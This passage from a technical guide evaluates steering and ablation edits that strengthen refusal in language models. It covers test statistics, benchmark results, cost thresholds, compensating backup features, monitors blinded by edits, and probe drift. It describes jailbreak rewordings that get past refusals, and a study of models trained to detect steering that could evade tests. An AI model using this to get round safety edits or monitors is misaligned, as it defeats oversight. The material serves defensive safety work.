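The thresholds and strengths worked out so far depend on measured error rates, which a careless test can get badly wrong. The operator needs to test the edit on requests that the unedited model answers harmfully and on reworded versions of them, because an edit may block only the wording it was tuned on. The most informative harmless requests are those that resemble the harmful ones, since the edit is most likely to act on them by mistake. The operator also needs to test general abilities, such as arithmetic and factual knowledge, and to check that the answers still make sense, because counting only harmful answers and refusals would miss gibberish.

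### How many trials a rare harm needs

Suppose an edited model gives no harmful answers in n trials. If its true miss rate were r, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/r. The result therefore rules out miss rates above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. One miss raises this limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

It takes 59 clean trials, meaning trials with no harmful answer, to show that an edit stops at least 95% of harmful answers, 299 to show that it stops 99%, and about 3,000 for 99.9%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to AdvBench, a common set of 520 harmful prompts. A clean result on all 520 puts the rate of harmful answers below about 0.57%, which is useful for common harms but not for rare ones. If a developer thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be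 0.1% or 0.05%, a clean result lowers the probability of the 0.1% rate only from 50% to 44%, while a single harmful answer raises it to 61%.

These figures assume roughly independent trials, but ten paraphrases of one request will often succeed or fail together. If a model refused all 20 versions of each of 50 requests, and the 1,000 trials were independent, the upper limit on the miss rate would be 0.3%. If the versions of each request always had the same result, there would be only 50 independent trials, and the limit would be 6%.

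Searching random traffic for misses is inefficient. In the running example, ablating on flagged requests lets through 73 harmful answers per million requests, so the operator would need about 41,000 random requests for a 95% chance of seeing one. Among requests known to be harmful, the miss rate is 14.5%, so 20 requests would be enough. Skilled attacks are even more efficient. Kaur calculates that if an attack breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attack is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%.

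*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% does not establish a count of zero unless the developer also gives the number of trials or the rounding rule. Developers also count different things, such as repeated runs of one task or tasks with up to 30 attempts each, so their totals can't simply replace n in the formula.

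### Testing next to a known failure

*PatchBench* tests edits on requests that a particular model is known to answer harmfully, and on similar requests. The researchers started with 27,870 prompts from 37 public jailbreak datasets and cut them to 15,314 by removing duplicates, malformed items and requests with only weak harmful intent. They gave these prompts to eight open models. The WildGuard classifier (not the prompt set of the same name used by O'Brien and colleagues) identified 6,380 answers that were unsafe and did what the request asked. A language model then ranked each model's answers by comparing them in pairs. The researchers read the top 200 for each model and kept 50, which gave 400 failures, mostly about weapons and cyberattacks.

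Another language model, Mistral Large, wrote 29 neighbours for each failure. Nineteen are harmful: ten paraphrases, two translations, and seven versions with altered punctuation, capitals, spelling or grammar. The other ten are harmless. Five keep the original request's structure but change its purpose, and five reuse its harmful words in a harmless request. The correction score is the percentage of harmful prompts, including the original, that the edited model refuses. The preservation score is the percentage of harmless neighbours that the edited model does not refuse.

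The researchers tested three methods whose edits depend on the input (CAST, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer) and one, AST, that adds CAST's refusal direction on every request. Each cell below gives the correction score, then the preservation score.

| Model | No edit | AlphaSteer | AdaSteer | AST | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 92.5 / 94.2 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 |
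| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 |

Even without an edit, the models refused 18% to 40% of the reworded harmful prompts, although each model had answered all the originals. Rewording a successful jailbreak often stops it from working, which is another reason to test several versions.

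The researchers also measured general knowledge with MMLU. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Model | AlphaSteer | AdaSteer | AST | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −4.88 | −2.50 | −20.81 | −3.44 |
| Mistral 7B | −10.29 | −11.85 | −21.62 | −1.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.50 | −5.81 | −6.20 | −0.07 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −10.20 | −4.00 | −17.20 | −0.52 |

CAST on Llama lost only 0.07 points on MMLU but 26.3 points of preservation, presumably because its gate stays closed on exam questions and opens on harmless prompts that look like harmful ones. A developer who checked only MMLU would have concluded that the edit did almost no damage. AdaSteer on Mistral showed the opposite pattern, losing almost 12 points on MMLU but only 3.2 points of preservation, so the neighbour test alone would have missed most of the damage.

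Comparing how often a method refuses each kind of harmless neighbour helps to show why it makes wrong refusals. AlphaSteer on Llama mostly refused harmless prompts with the same structure as the harmful ones, while CAST on Gemma was more likely to refuse those with the same words. A developer could add more of the kind that is wrongly refused to the harmless examples used for tuning.

The preservation score probably understates the harm to benign requests, because a wrong or garbled answer still counts as preserved. WildGuard's refusal labels matched the majority of three human annotators in 92.6% of 202 cases. It missed refusals more often than it labeled other responses as refusals, which also slightly inflates the preservation score.

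All four methods strengthen refusal and none is an ablation, so the results can't show whether weakening a harm-promoting feature is better than removing it. The same test would work for either intervention, though.

### Reading the scores as costs

The best method depends on how much could be lost through each kind of error. The total expected harm is the loss if every harmful request got through, which equals the number of harmful requests multiplied by the loss from each miss. The total benign loss is the loss if the model refused every harmless request, which equals the number of harmless requests multiplied by the loss from each needless refusal.

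On Qwen, AST refuses 3.1 more of every hundred harmful prompts than AlphaSteer does, and 27.4 more of every hundred harmless ones. AST is therefore better only if the total expected harm is more than 27.4/3.1, or 8.8, times the total benign cost. Repeating this calculation for every pair of methods gives the best choice at each ratio:

| Model | Do nothing | AlphaSteer | AdaSteer | AST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
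| Qwen 2.5 3B | below 0.08 | 0.08 to 8.8 | never | above 8.8 |
| Mistral 7B | below 0.07 | never | 0.07 to 2.6 | above 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | below 0.41 | 0.41 to 10.6 | above 10.6 | never |
| Gemma 3 4B | below 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.37 | above 0.37 | never |

On Llama and Gemma, AdaSteer beats AST at any ratio because it does better on both scores. If a miss counts as 100 and a needless refusal as 10, a ratio of 8.8 corresponds to about 47% of requests being harmful, and a ratio of 2.6 to about a fifth. These shares apply to requests like those in the test, where harmful requests are much more common than in ordinary traffic.

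Some of these thresholds depend on very small differences. When the researchers had GPT-4o write the neighbours instead, AlphaSteer beat AST on both scores on Qwen, so the 8.8 threshold no longer applies. On Mistral, AST's threshold rose from 2.6 to 3.8, and AlphaSteer became its closest rival. On Gemma, AST refused slightly more harmful prompts than AdaSteer, but would need a ratio of about 44 to be the better choice. It is much more certain that AST refuses far too many harmless requests on these four models than that any particular ratio is right.

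The table also compares each method at only one setting. The researchers chose each setting by its average success on two kinds of harmful prompt and two kinds of harmless prompt, which gives the two sides equal weight. An operator who cares nine times as much about harm as about needless refusals should first retune AlphaSteer to refuse more before considering AST.

CAST is never the best choice in the table, but it lost the least accuracy on MMLU on three of the four models. Suppose that on Mistral, 1% of harmless requests resemble the harmless neighbours and the other 99% lose as much accuracy as the model lost on MMLU. If a wrong answer costs 1 and the other costs stay the same, the benign cost per request is about 0.12 for AdaSteer and 0.02 for CAST. AdaSteer's better record on harmful prompts outweighs this difference only if more than about 1 request in 100 is harmful. At 1 in 2,000,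 CAST has a much lower cost than AdaSteer, and doing nothing has a slightly lower cost than CAST.

Rankings can also change between models. On Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model (109 billion parameters), AST preserved 94.5% of harmless neighbours and AlphaSteer only 74.8%, the reverse of the usual order. AST also corrected less there (62.5% against 79.7%), so the difference may come as much from the chosen strength as from the method. An operator should repeat the comparison on the model they plan to use.

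### Damage that one benchmark misses

In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues found that Phi-3 Mini lost accuracy when they forced a refusal feature to a high value. To test whether refusal itself was the cause, they made the same edit to a feature for Western philosophy. Accuracy could fall even further, and the edited model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from forcing a feature to a high value, whatever the feature represents. Llama 3.1 8B also lost accuracy, with a refusal edit lowering its score by 9 points on MMLU and by 18 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

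They also tried a system prompt that asked Phi-3 Mini to consider safety before answering. It cut the average success rate of a multi-turn attack from 56% to 29%, while the stronger feature edit cut it to 33%. The system prompt barely changed MMLU or GSM8K scores. However, it stopped only 70% of adversarial single prompts, compared with 96% for the edit. It also led the model to refuse 55% of XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?", compared with 46% under the edit. A comparison of editing methods should include a baseline like this because it takes almost no effort to try.

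MMLU can miss damage to reasoning. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, removed 1,600 randomly chosen autoencoder units from Gemma 2 9B. MMLU fell only from 69% to 68%, while GSM8K fell from 70% to 38%. This is probably because an MMLU question needs a single choice, while a GSM8K problem needs several correct steps in a row. In other cases MMLU is more sensitive. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a method for steering Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty lowered MMLU by 16 points, a sharper loss than on two tests of conversation. The method had misclassified neutral tokens as needing correction.

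In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) make the clearest case for measuring coherence separately. Their experiments, unlike those in *PatchBench*, included removing harm-promoting features. They found autoencoder units that fire on profanity and slurs in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and either set them to zero or subtracted a fixed multiple of a unit's direction. They then measured toxicity on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke it, had another model judge the fluency of 250 outputs, and ran seven standard benchmarks.

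Zeroing the units moderately lowered the average toxicity score (on a scale from 0 to 1), by about 0.14 on GPT-2 and 0.05 to 0.08 on Gemma. Strong subtraction at a layer near the middle of GPT-2 brought toxicity close to zero, but at strengths of 1.5 and above, nearly all of the model's output was incoherent. Even at 2.5, its benchmark scores fell by at most about 6%. A benchmark in which a model chooses among given answers doesn't test whether it can still write a sentence. On Gemma, strong subtraction reduced toxicity to 0.11, and the text stayed mostly fluent.

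Full ablation changed the unit less than the fixed subtraction, which was as large as 2.5 times the unit's highest recorded value. The study therefore doesn't compare attenuation with ablation. That comparison would require removing, say, half of each unit's current value and running the same three kinds of test.

Standard benchmarks also leave out most of the ways a model can change. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) scored 67 behaviours in three models while steering one behaviour at a time, at strengths low enough to avoid degenerate text. Between a third and a half of the pairs of steered and measured behaviours showed a significant side effect, typically a shift of 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale. Some behaviours affected each other in opposite directions. In one Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty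 more often, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

The overlap between two directions shows how much an edit along one changes the activation along the other, but Ong and colleagues found that it explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects on behaviour. Low overlap with the refusal direction did not indicate that an edit would leave refusal unchanged. Operators therefore need to directly measure the behaviours that matter to users.

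### Comparing methods on equal terms

A weak edit nearly always looks less damaging than a strong one, so comparing two methods at their default strengths reveals little. Luo and colleagues recommend comparing the damage from edits that prevent the same amount of harm, and also comparing the results of edits that change activations by the same amount. The table shows why it helps to do both, using two ways of strengthening refusal in Gemma 2 9B. It gives the size of each edit relative to the activation.

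| Edit | Size | Harmful requests answered | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90.8% | 70.0% | 69.2% |
| Add a refusal direction | 0.24 | 36.3% | 67.1% | 68.3% |
| Amplify refusal units | 0.24 | 17.3% | 51.3% | 63.3% |
| Add a refusal direction | 0.42 | 18.1% | 67.7% | 67.8% |

At the same size, 0.24, amplifying the units prevents more harm but does more damage. At nearly the same level of harm, in the last two rows, adding a direction is clearly better because the GSM8K score is 16 points higher. An operator cares about harm and usefulness, not the size of the change to the activations, so the comparison at similar harm should decide the choice. The comparison at the same size is more useful for explaining why one method works better.

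The edits should also act at the same layers. A change spread over every layer is weaker at each one than a change of the same total size at a single layer, and in one comparison by Luo and colleagues, matching the layers reversed the result. Luo and colleagues also count an answer as harmful only if it is coherent, and they check the verdicts with a second judge. The second check is sensible because, on one edited 2-billion-parameter model, the first judge counted 48% of answers as harmful and the second only 1%.

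The operator then has to test the chosen setting on new data, because the best result in a sweep is partly luck. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) did this for seven behaviours in four models, steering each behaviour up and down. For each of the 56 combinations, it considered only strengths that kept losses on three benchmarks within a set limit, chose the one with the largest effect, and tested it unchanged on new questions.

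| Allowed loss (points) | Settings that steered at all | Still effective and within budget on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The effects on behaviour held up well, so most of the failures came from lost ability. Some failures at the strictest budget may be false, because Raj required the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to stay within the budget. If an edit changes 5% of 1,500 answers, improving as many as it spoils, the true loss is zero but the margin of error is still about one point. An operator who wants to hold losses to one point therefore needs to test on more than 1,500 questions.

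Staying within the budget did not protect abilities outside it. At the three-point budget, GSM8K scores fell by 10 points on average, although with only 64 questions the drop was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases. Steering was also less reliable when the models wrote freely than when they chose between two fixed answers. In free writing, steering towards refusal gave an average refusal score of 2.51 out of 4, slightly below the unsteered 2.62. Safety tests should therefore use full answers to realistic requests.

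### When an accurate alarm is not worth acting on

Even good measurements of a detector don't show that acting on its output will help. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied monitors that predict when a simulated robot arm is about to fail. If the monitor raises an alarm, the robot stops, resets and tries again. The study measured penalties in resets and gave a typical successful attempt a penalty of 0.1.

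On one set of tasks, the robot failed 13.7% of the time, and a simple monitor that watched for lack of movement caught 88% of the failures. But it caught them late, so stopping saved only about 0.09 resets' worth of time. A false alarm cost about 1.24, because it threw away an attempt that would have succeeded. The highest false-alarm rate at which the monitor pays for itself is the odds of failure, multiplied by the share caught and the saving, and divided by the cost of a false alarm:

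(0.137/0.863) × 0.88 × 0.09 / 1.24 ≈ 1%.

The researchers set the monitor's threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5%, but on new data the rate was 7.25%. Using the monitor led to 0.08 more resets per completed task than ignoring it. Even a detector that caught every failure immediately would have needed a false-alarm rate of no more than about 3% to avoid adding resets.

Across all monitors and test sets, 61 of 75 results on five standard measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors. But acting on a monitor did not reliably reduce the loss from errors, compared with never intervening, in any of the 15 cases. Comparing a monitor with random alarms is too easy a test, because a monitor with deliberately reversed scores passed it on all four test sets.

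The result depends on how common failures are and on what the robot does after an alarm. In three of six tests on tasks where the robot failed more often, one monitor had a lower estimated cost than never intervening. Replacing the reset with a short recovery routine, after which the robot carried on, cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but still didn't make any monitor reliably worthwhile on the main tasks. The experiments were simulated and the researchers chose the costs, so the exact rates won't carry over to language models.

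The calculation still applies. In the running example, with a base rate of 1 in 2,000 and a detector that catches 90% of harmful requests, ablation is better than doing nothing only if the false-alarm rate is below 1.07%. For half-strength attenuation, the limit is 2.14%. The detector's actual false-alarm rate is 1%, which is so close to the limit for ablation that the operator would need to test about 80,000 harmless requests to be reasonably sure ablation is better than doing nothing, compared with about 300 for attenuation.

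## How attenuation and ablation fail in use

Ablation also has little room for error in the share of harmful answers it stops. In the running example, ablating a flagged request beats doing nothing only if it stops at least 89% of harmful answers, and the example assumes 95%. Half-strength attenuation needs to stop only about 22%, and the example assumes 47.5%. In use, an edit can fail because it stops less harm than expected (e falls), it damages harmless requests more (B rises), or the operator has the wrong probability of harm (p).

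### Other features can replace an ablated one

A model often has several features that can produce the same behaviour, so removing one may change that behaviour less than the feature's normal contribution suggests. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues found such backup features for refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B (*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, AAAI 2026). Using 861 harmful prompts, they searched for sets of autoencoder units whose removal made the models answer. Ablating the 2,538 units they found in Gemma made it answer 33% of the prompts, and ablating the 110 they found in Llama made it answer 70%. Removing equal numbers of random active units made Gemma answer only five prompts and Llama none.

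Many of these units, 1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama, were silent on the prompts where they mattered, meaning their value was zero. Ablating them still made a difference, even though ablation only sets a unit to zero. When the researchers left them out of the ablation, the number of prompts answered fell from roughly 280 to 103 in Gemma and from roughly 600 to 372 in Llama. The silent units must have become active once the others were ablated, and kept the model refusing. When the researchers checked this directly in Llama, 74% of the silent units they examined switched on after the ablation, nearly all at the marker that opens every text.

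Refusal is protective, so these backups made the models safer. Similar backups for a harm-promoting feature would let a model keep giving harmful answers after an ablation. The study didn't test this, and it covers only two fairly small models. Backups can also sit at other tokens. *Many Are My Names* (2026) points out that a model reads the same information at more than one token, so a behaviour removed at one token can return from another.

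Attenuation doesn't avoid the problem entirely. The compensating neurons that Ahmad and colleagues studied already opposed the model's verdict before any edit, and weakening the main neurons triggered their compensating response. As the main signal went from normal to fully reversed, one neuron's contribution in Gemma 2 9B moved from −2.1 to +3.9. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a small Pythia model, where the backup response grew as researchers removed ten attention heads one at a time. The silent refusal units seem to turn on abruptly, but an autoencoder unit reads zero until its input passes a threshold, so a gradual increase in input could produce the same result. This is a guess, but if the input does rise gradually, a half-strength edit might leave some backups below their thresholds, which would favour attenuation.

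*SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, June 2026) showed that suppressed behaviour can return while a clamp stays in place. When this compensation happens, the logged feature stays at zero while harmful answers continue, so the operator has to count harmful answers. If the operator measured e on complete answers to realistic requests, e already includes the compensation on those requests, but not if they inferred e from the feature's contribution in the unedited model.

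Finding the backups takes a second round of ablation, because a backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component while the model is intact. The method in *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures each component's importance before and after removing the main ones and selects those whose importance grows. The operator can then edit the backups too, but each extra edit may further degrade the model's performance on benign requests.

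### The running example with a weaker ablation

Suppose that, because of compensation, ablation stops 60% of harmful answers instead of 95%, while its benign cost stays at 4. Ablation then beats doing nothing only when the chance of harm is above 6.25%, and beats half strength only when it is above 19.4%. For a flagged request with a 4.3% chance of harm, an operator who kept ablating would have an expected cost of 5.55, compared with 4.31 for doing nothing and 3.22 for half strength.

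The table gives total costs per million requests at a base rate of 1 in 2,000, where doing nothing costs 50,000.

| Harmful answers stopped (ablation / half strength) | Half strength is best when p is between | Ablate when flagged | Half strength when flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% / 47.5% | 2.06% and 5.94% | 47,230 | 38,620 |
| 60% / 47.5% | 2.06% and 19.4% | 62,980 | 38,620 |
| 60% / 30% | 3.2% and 9.1% | 62,980 | 46,495 |

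In the middle row, ablation lets through fewer harmful answers than half strength (230 against 286), but each additional harmful answer it prevents adds 533 in benign cost, over five times the 100 that the operator assigned to a miss. Half strength is the best choice for flagged requests whenever a miss costs between 47 and 533, up from the original upper limit of 140.

The middle row favors attenuation because it assumes compensation affects only ablation. The last row reduces both edits by the same proportion, which fits the findings of Ahmad and colleagues better. In that row, half strength is still the best of the three options for flagged requests, but it costs only 7% less than doing nothing.

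### Features that harmless requests also use

An edit does more damage than expected when harmless work also depends on the edited feature. A feature for violence might also help a model write about history or first aid. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) gives a small example from a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. Researchers subtracted a feature for checking an answer in several ways, and the average number of such checks fell from 13 to 9 per response. Accuracy on a 2024 mathematics contest also fell, from 46.7% to 43.3%. The difference is one problem in 30, which is weak evidence of damage, though less checking would plausibly cause mistakes.

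*SteeringSafety* (2025) reports that suppressing refusal fairly consistently worsened social behaviours such as sycophancy. Most other side effects varied by method, model and behaviour, and some persisted even when a gate controlled the steering.

The damage may be limited to a few topics, and an average over all traffic can hide it, so the operator should compare harmless answers on each topic with the edit on and off. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) examines whether simple statistics, such as which units are active together, can predict the damage before anyone makes the edit. Such predictions could help an operator choose which features to test first.

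The failure raises B and usually favours a softer edit. If the benign costs in the running example doubled to 8 for ablation and 2 for half strength, a flagged request would cost 7.87 with ablation, 4.18 with half strength and 4.31 with no edit. But if nearly all the damage falls on a subject where harm is rare, switching the edit off for that subject is better than weakening it everywhere.

### Monitors that read the edited feature

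Suppose a monitor flags an activation when its level along v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) is above 6. The two activations in the worked example have levels of 10 and 0. Ablation sets both levels to 0, so the monitor never flags anything. Half-strength scaling changes them to 5 and 0, so the monitor misses the stronger activation unless the operator lowers the threshold to about 3. A cap at 5 leaves lower levels unchanged and reduces all higher levels to 5.

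If the monitor reads the feature after the edit, flags drop sharply on the day the edit goes live, even though the edit hasn't changed e or B. The drop is easily mistaken for success, but it means the operator can no longer tell which requests have a high p. The operator can avoid this by taking the monitor's reading at a point in the model before the edit, or before the first edited layer if the edit covers several. Attenuation does less damage here than ablation, but that is a poor reason to choose it when the problem is so easy to avoid.

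Another remedy is to retrain the monitor on edited activations. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, removed the direction that a probe used and trained a new probe on what was left. In tests on small models that tracked the state of a sequence, such as the depth of nested brackets, the new probe almost always did as well as the original. A model can store the same fact in two places. For example, if an edit changes the pair (y, y) in an activation to (0, y), a probe that reads the first number fails, but a new probe can read the second.

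A retrained monitor that works well also shows that the ablation left the information in the model, which may still be using it. But the information can remain even if the retrained monitor fails. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a small model from which researchers repeatedly erased a piece of information during training. When they erased it frequently, the model learned to use the information in a form that a linear probe couldn't read. An operator who trains a model with an ablation in place should therefore test its behaviour, even if probes find little or nothing.

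### Very strong features

Halving a very strong feature still leaves a lot of it, while a cap or an ablation limits what is left. Suppose a harmful answer follows whenever the remaining level is above 6. Half strength then stops harmful answers to requests that start between 6 and 12, but not to requests that start higher. If attackers find wording that produces higher levels, or users move to subjects that do, half strength stops a smaller share of harmful answers, while capping and ablation stop the same share as before. In the running example, half strength is never the best choice once it stops less than 23.75% of harmful answers. When this failure occurs, most of the harmful answers that get through come from requests with the highest levels before the edit, so the operator has to log that level to detect it.

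Levels can shift a lot without any attack. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The models stayed close to their assistant character in coding and writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position. An edit tuned on coding requests could therefore be too weak when a user starts talking about their troubles. A floor like the one they used, by contrast, makes a larger correction when the model drifts further.

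### Long conversations and agent tasks

Small leaks also add up when a user can keep asking, or when an AI agent takes many steps. If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

| Harmful attempts | Half strength | Ablation that stops 95% | Ablation that stops 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 5% | 40% |
| 5 | 98% | 23% | 92% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 64% | over 99.9% |

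If one answer does all the damage, as with instructions for a weapon, the operator should compare whole conversations. Over five requests, half strength has a benign cost of 5 and prevents only 2.4% of harmful conversations from succeeding, while the original ablation has a benign cost of 20 and prevents 77%. The benign cost per unit of harm prevented is about 207 for half strength and 26 for ablation. Real attempts are not independent, so the true numbers would be less extreme. Half strength was worth having for single requests, but on these figures it is never the best choice for whole conversations. If each answer does separate damage, as with insults, the figures for single requests still apply.

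The edit's effect can also change as a conversation goes on. *DIAL* (2026) describes a method that steers every token towards a requested concept. At the tenth turn, the method had an overall score of 0.75, while a version trained on long contexts stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports tests of several methods that were tuned on the first turn and run for 20 turns. With a standard fixed vector, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the requested concept fell from 36% to 10%, because the model got stuck repeating itself. The paper's own method fell only from 93% to 80%.

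Fixed vectors also caused the most repetition in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. Two methods that edited only tokens below a threshold caused less, and kept replies coherent over ten turns of emotional support. These studies all strengthen a behaviour, so they don't show how well removing one works over a conversation. But they are a good reason to test any edit on long conversations before using it there.

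### The wrong feature

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports a case in which features detected a behaviour but couldn't change it. Probes could detect when seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, were making things up. Researchers then steered each model along the probes' directions at six strengths, but no false answer became correct in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength. They steered only one token position at one layer, so a broader edit might have done better.

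Editing some features has almost no effect on the rate of harmful answers, whether the operator attenuates or ablates them. A harder edit to such a feature only makes responses to benign requests worse, so the remedy is to find another feature.

A less obvious mistake is to overlook a protective feature because it is inactive. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) distinguishes features that nothing in the prompt activates from features that the prompt would activate if other features weren't suppressing them. Swain and Dutta looked for the second kind in five models with up to 8 billion parameters.

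For each model, the researchers ablated, one at a time, 50 features that were more active on refused harmful prompts than on benign ones. Between 78% and 100% of the features turned at least one refusal into a harmful answer. That is a lenient criterion, but the most important feature did so in 82.5% of trials. The researchers then compared refused requests with reworded versions that got past the refusal. The activation of the features their method ranked highest fell by up to 80%, and the opposing push from other features typically grew to two to four times its previous strength.

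These features weakened during the attacks but did not go completely silent, and Swain and Dutta had chosen them because they were active on refused prompts. The results are therefore weaker evidence about permanently inactive features than the paper's framing suggests. Still, an operator who looks only at features active during harmful answers would find the ones that promote harm and miss the loss of a protective one. Ablating or attenuating the visible feature could then stop much less harm than expected. Comparing refused and answered versions of the same request would reveal the missing feature.

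In tests, putting one feature back was rarely enough to restore refusal. A feature's importance is also a poor guide to whether an attack has weakened it. In one Gemma model, the feature whose removal undid the most refusals became 16% stronger under attack.

### Models that can detect steering

Tests of an edit could mislead if the model detected the edit to its activations and behaved differently as a result. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report whether a vector had been added to their activations and which concept it represented. The best model detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts it had not seen in training, and none of the seven reported a vector when none had been added. Without this training, the models detected at most 8%.

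In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate was close to zero at edit strengths below 1 but exceeded 90% at a strength of 2. This slightly favours soft edits, but an edit too weak to detect may also be too weak to prevent harm. The trained models mostly recognised vectors similar to those in their training and missed random directions, so they had not learned to detect edits in general. The study also added vectors rather than removing features.

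Detection didn't help the models resist steering. Steering towards a wrong answer succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often in the trained models than in the originals. These results show no sign of a model using what it detects to get around an edit, so detection is not yet a strong reason to prefer attenuation. An operator can check for detection by asking the model about edits with the edit on and off. If the answers differ, the value of e measured in obvious tests may not hold in ordinary use.

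### Changes after calibration

The edit should be harder when the base rate is higher, and softer or absent when it is lower. New users can also bring new languages and subjects, which change the detector's false-alarm rate and how much the edit harms responses to benign inputs, even if the base rate stays the same.

Changes to the model are easier to notice but can do a lot of damage to probes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small models, updated the models in twelve ways and retested the unchanged probes, measuring how often each ranked a positive example above a negative one. This rate fell by at least five points in only 2% of tests after quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, but in 43% to 54% of tests after fine-tuning. Privacy probes got worse by the most and refusal probes by the least.

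Across all the updates, the share of harmful prompts that harmfulness probes caught at a 1% false-alarm rate typically fell by 10 percentage points. If the detector in the running example went from catching 90% to catching 80%, the chance of harm after a flag would fall from 4.3% to 3.8%. That is just below the 4.04% at which ablation becomes worthwhile, but still well within the range for half strength.

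The damage is often easy to repair. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and learned a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered half its lost accuracy, which is a lenient test, but the repaired probes for privacy and harmfulness came close to their original accuracy or exceeded it.

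The edit may still work after an update that breaks the detector. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, researchers applied an honesty direction from Llama 3.3 70B to a version that fine-tuning on risky financial advice had made less honest. That version's honesty score rose from 46% to between 75% and 79%, depending on the method. This result covers one direction in one model, so the operator should still test both the edit and the detector after an update.

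### What to log and when to act

For each request, the operator should log the detector's score, the feature's level before and after the edit, the strength applied, and the versions of the model, detector and edit. These logs don't include the answers the unedited model would have given, so the operator also has to rerun a sample of requests with the edit off, in a test environment where nobody receives the answers.

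In the running example, four regular checks would catch most of the failures above:

| Check | Expected result | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun 1,000 flagged requests without the edit | 43 harmful answers | Below about 21, stop editing; above about 59, ablate |
| Run ablation on 20 requests that the unedited model answers harmfully | 1 harmful answer | At 4 or more, switch to half strength and run a larger test |
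| Compare harmless answers with and without ablation | Benign cost of 4 | Above 4.28, ablation is worse than doing nothing |
| Compare harmless answers with and without half strength | Benign cost of 1 | Above 2.14, half strength is worse than doing nothing |

The second check needs only 20 independent requests. Four or more failures would occur just 1.6% of the time if ablation still stops 95% of harmful answers, but 98% of the time if it now stops only 60%. The operator should use new requests for each check and include some long conversations.

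Operators should recalibrate after any fine-tuning, before the new model goes into use. They should also recalibrate for a new language, a new group of users or a published attack. After quantization, they should run a quick check. When recalibrating, they should start with the detector, because the other settings depend on its scores.

Recalibration takes time because people have to label requests, so the operator also needs a way to roll back immediately. If the trouble began with a model update, the operator should restore the old model, detector and edit together, since they were calibrated as a set. If ablation is stopping too little harm or damaging too many harmless answers, the operator can drop to half strength, provided it passes its own checks.

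If neither attenuation nor ablation works, switching both off leaves flagged requests with no protection. The operator could refuse all flagged requests until there is a fix, which costs about 9.6 per flagged request if each needless refusal costs 10. Refusing them is better than leaving them unprotected only if a miss costs more than about 222.
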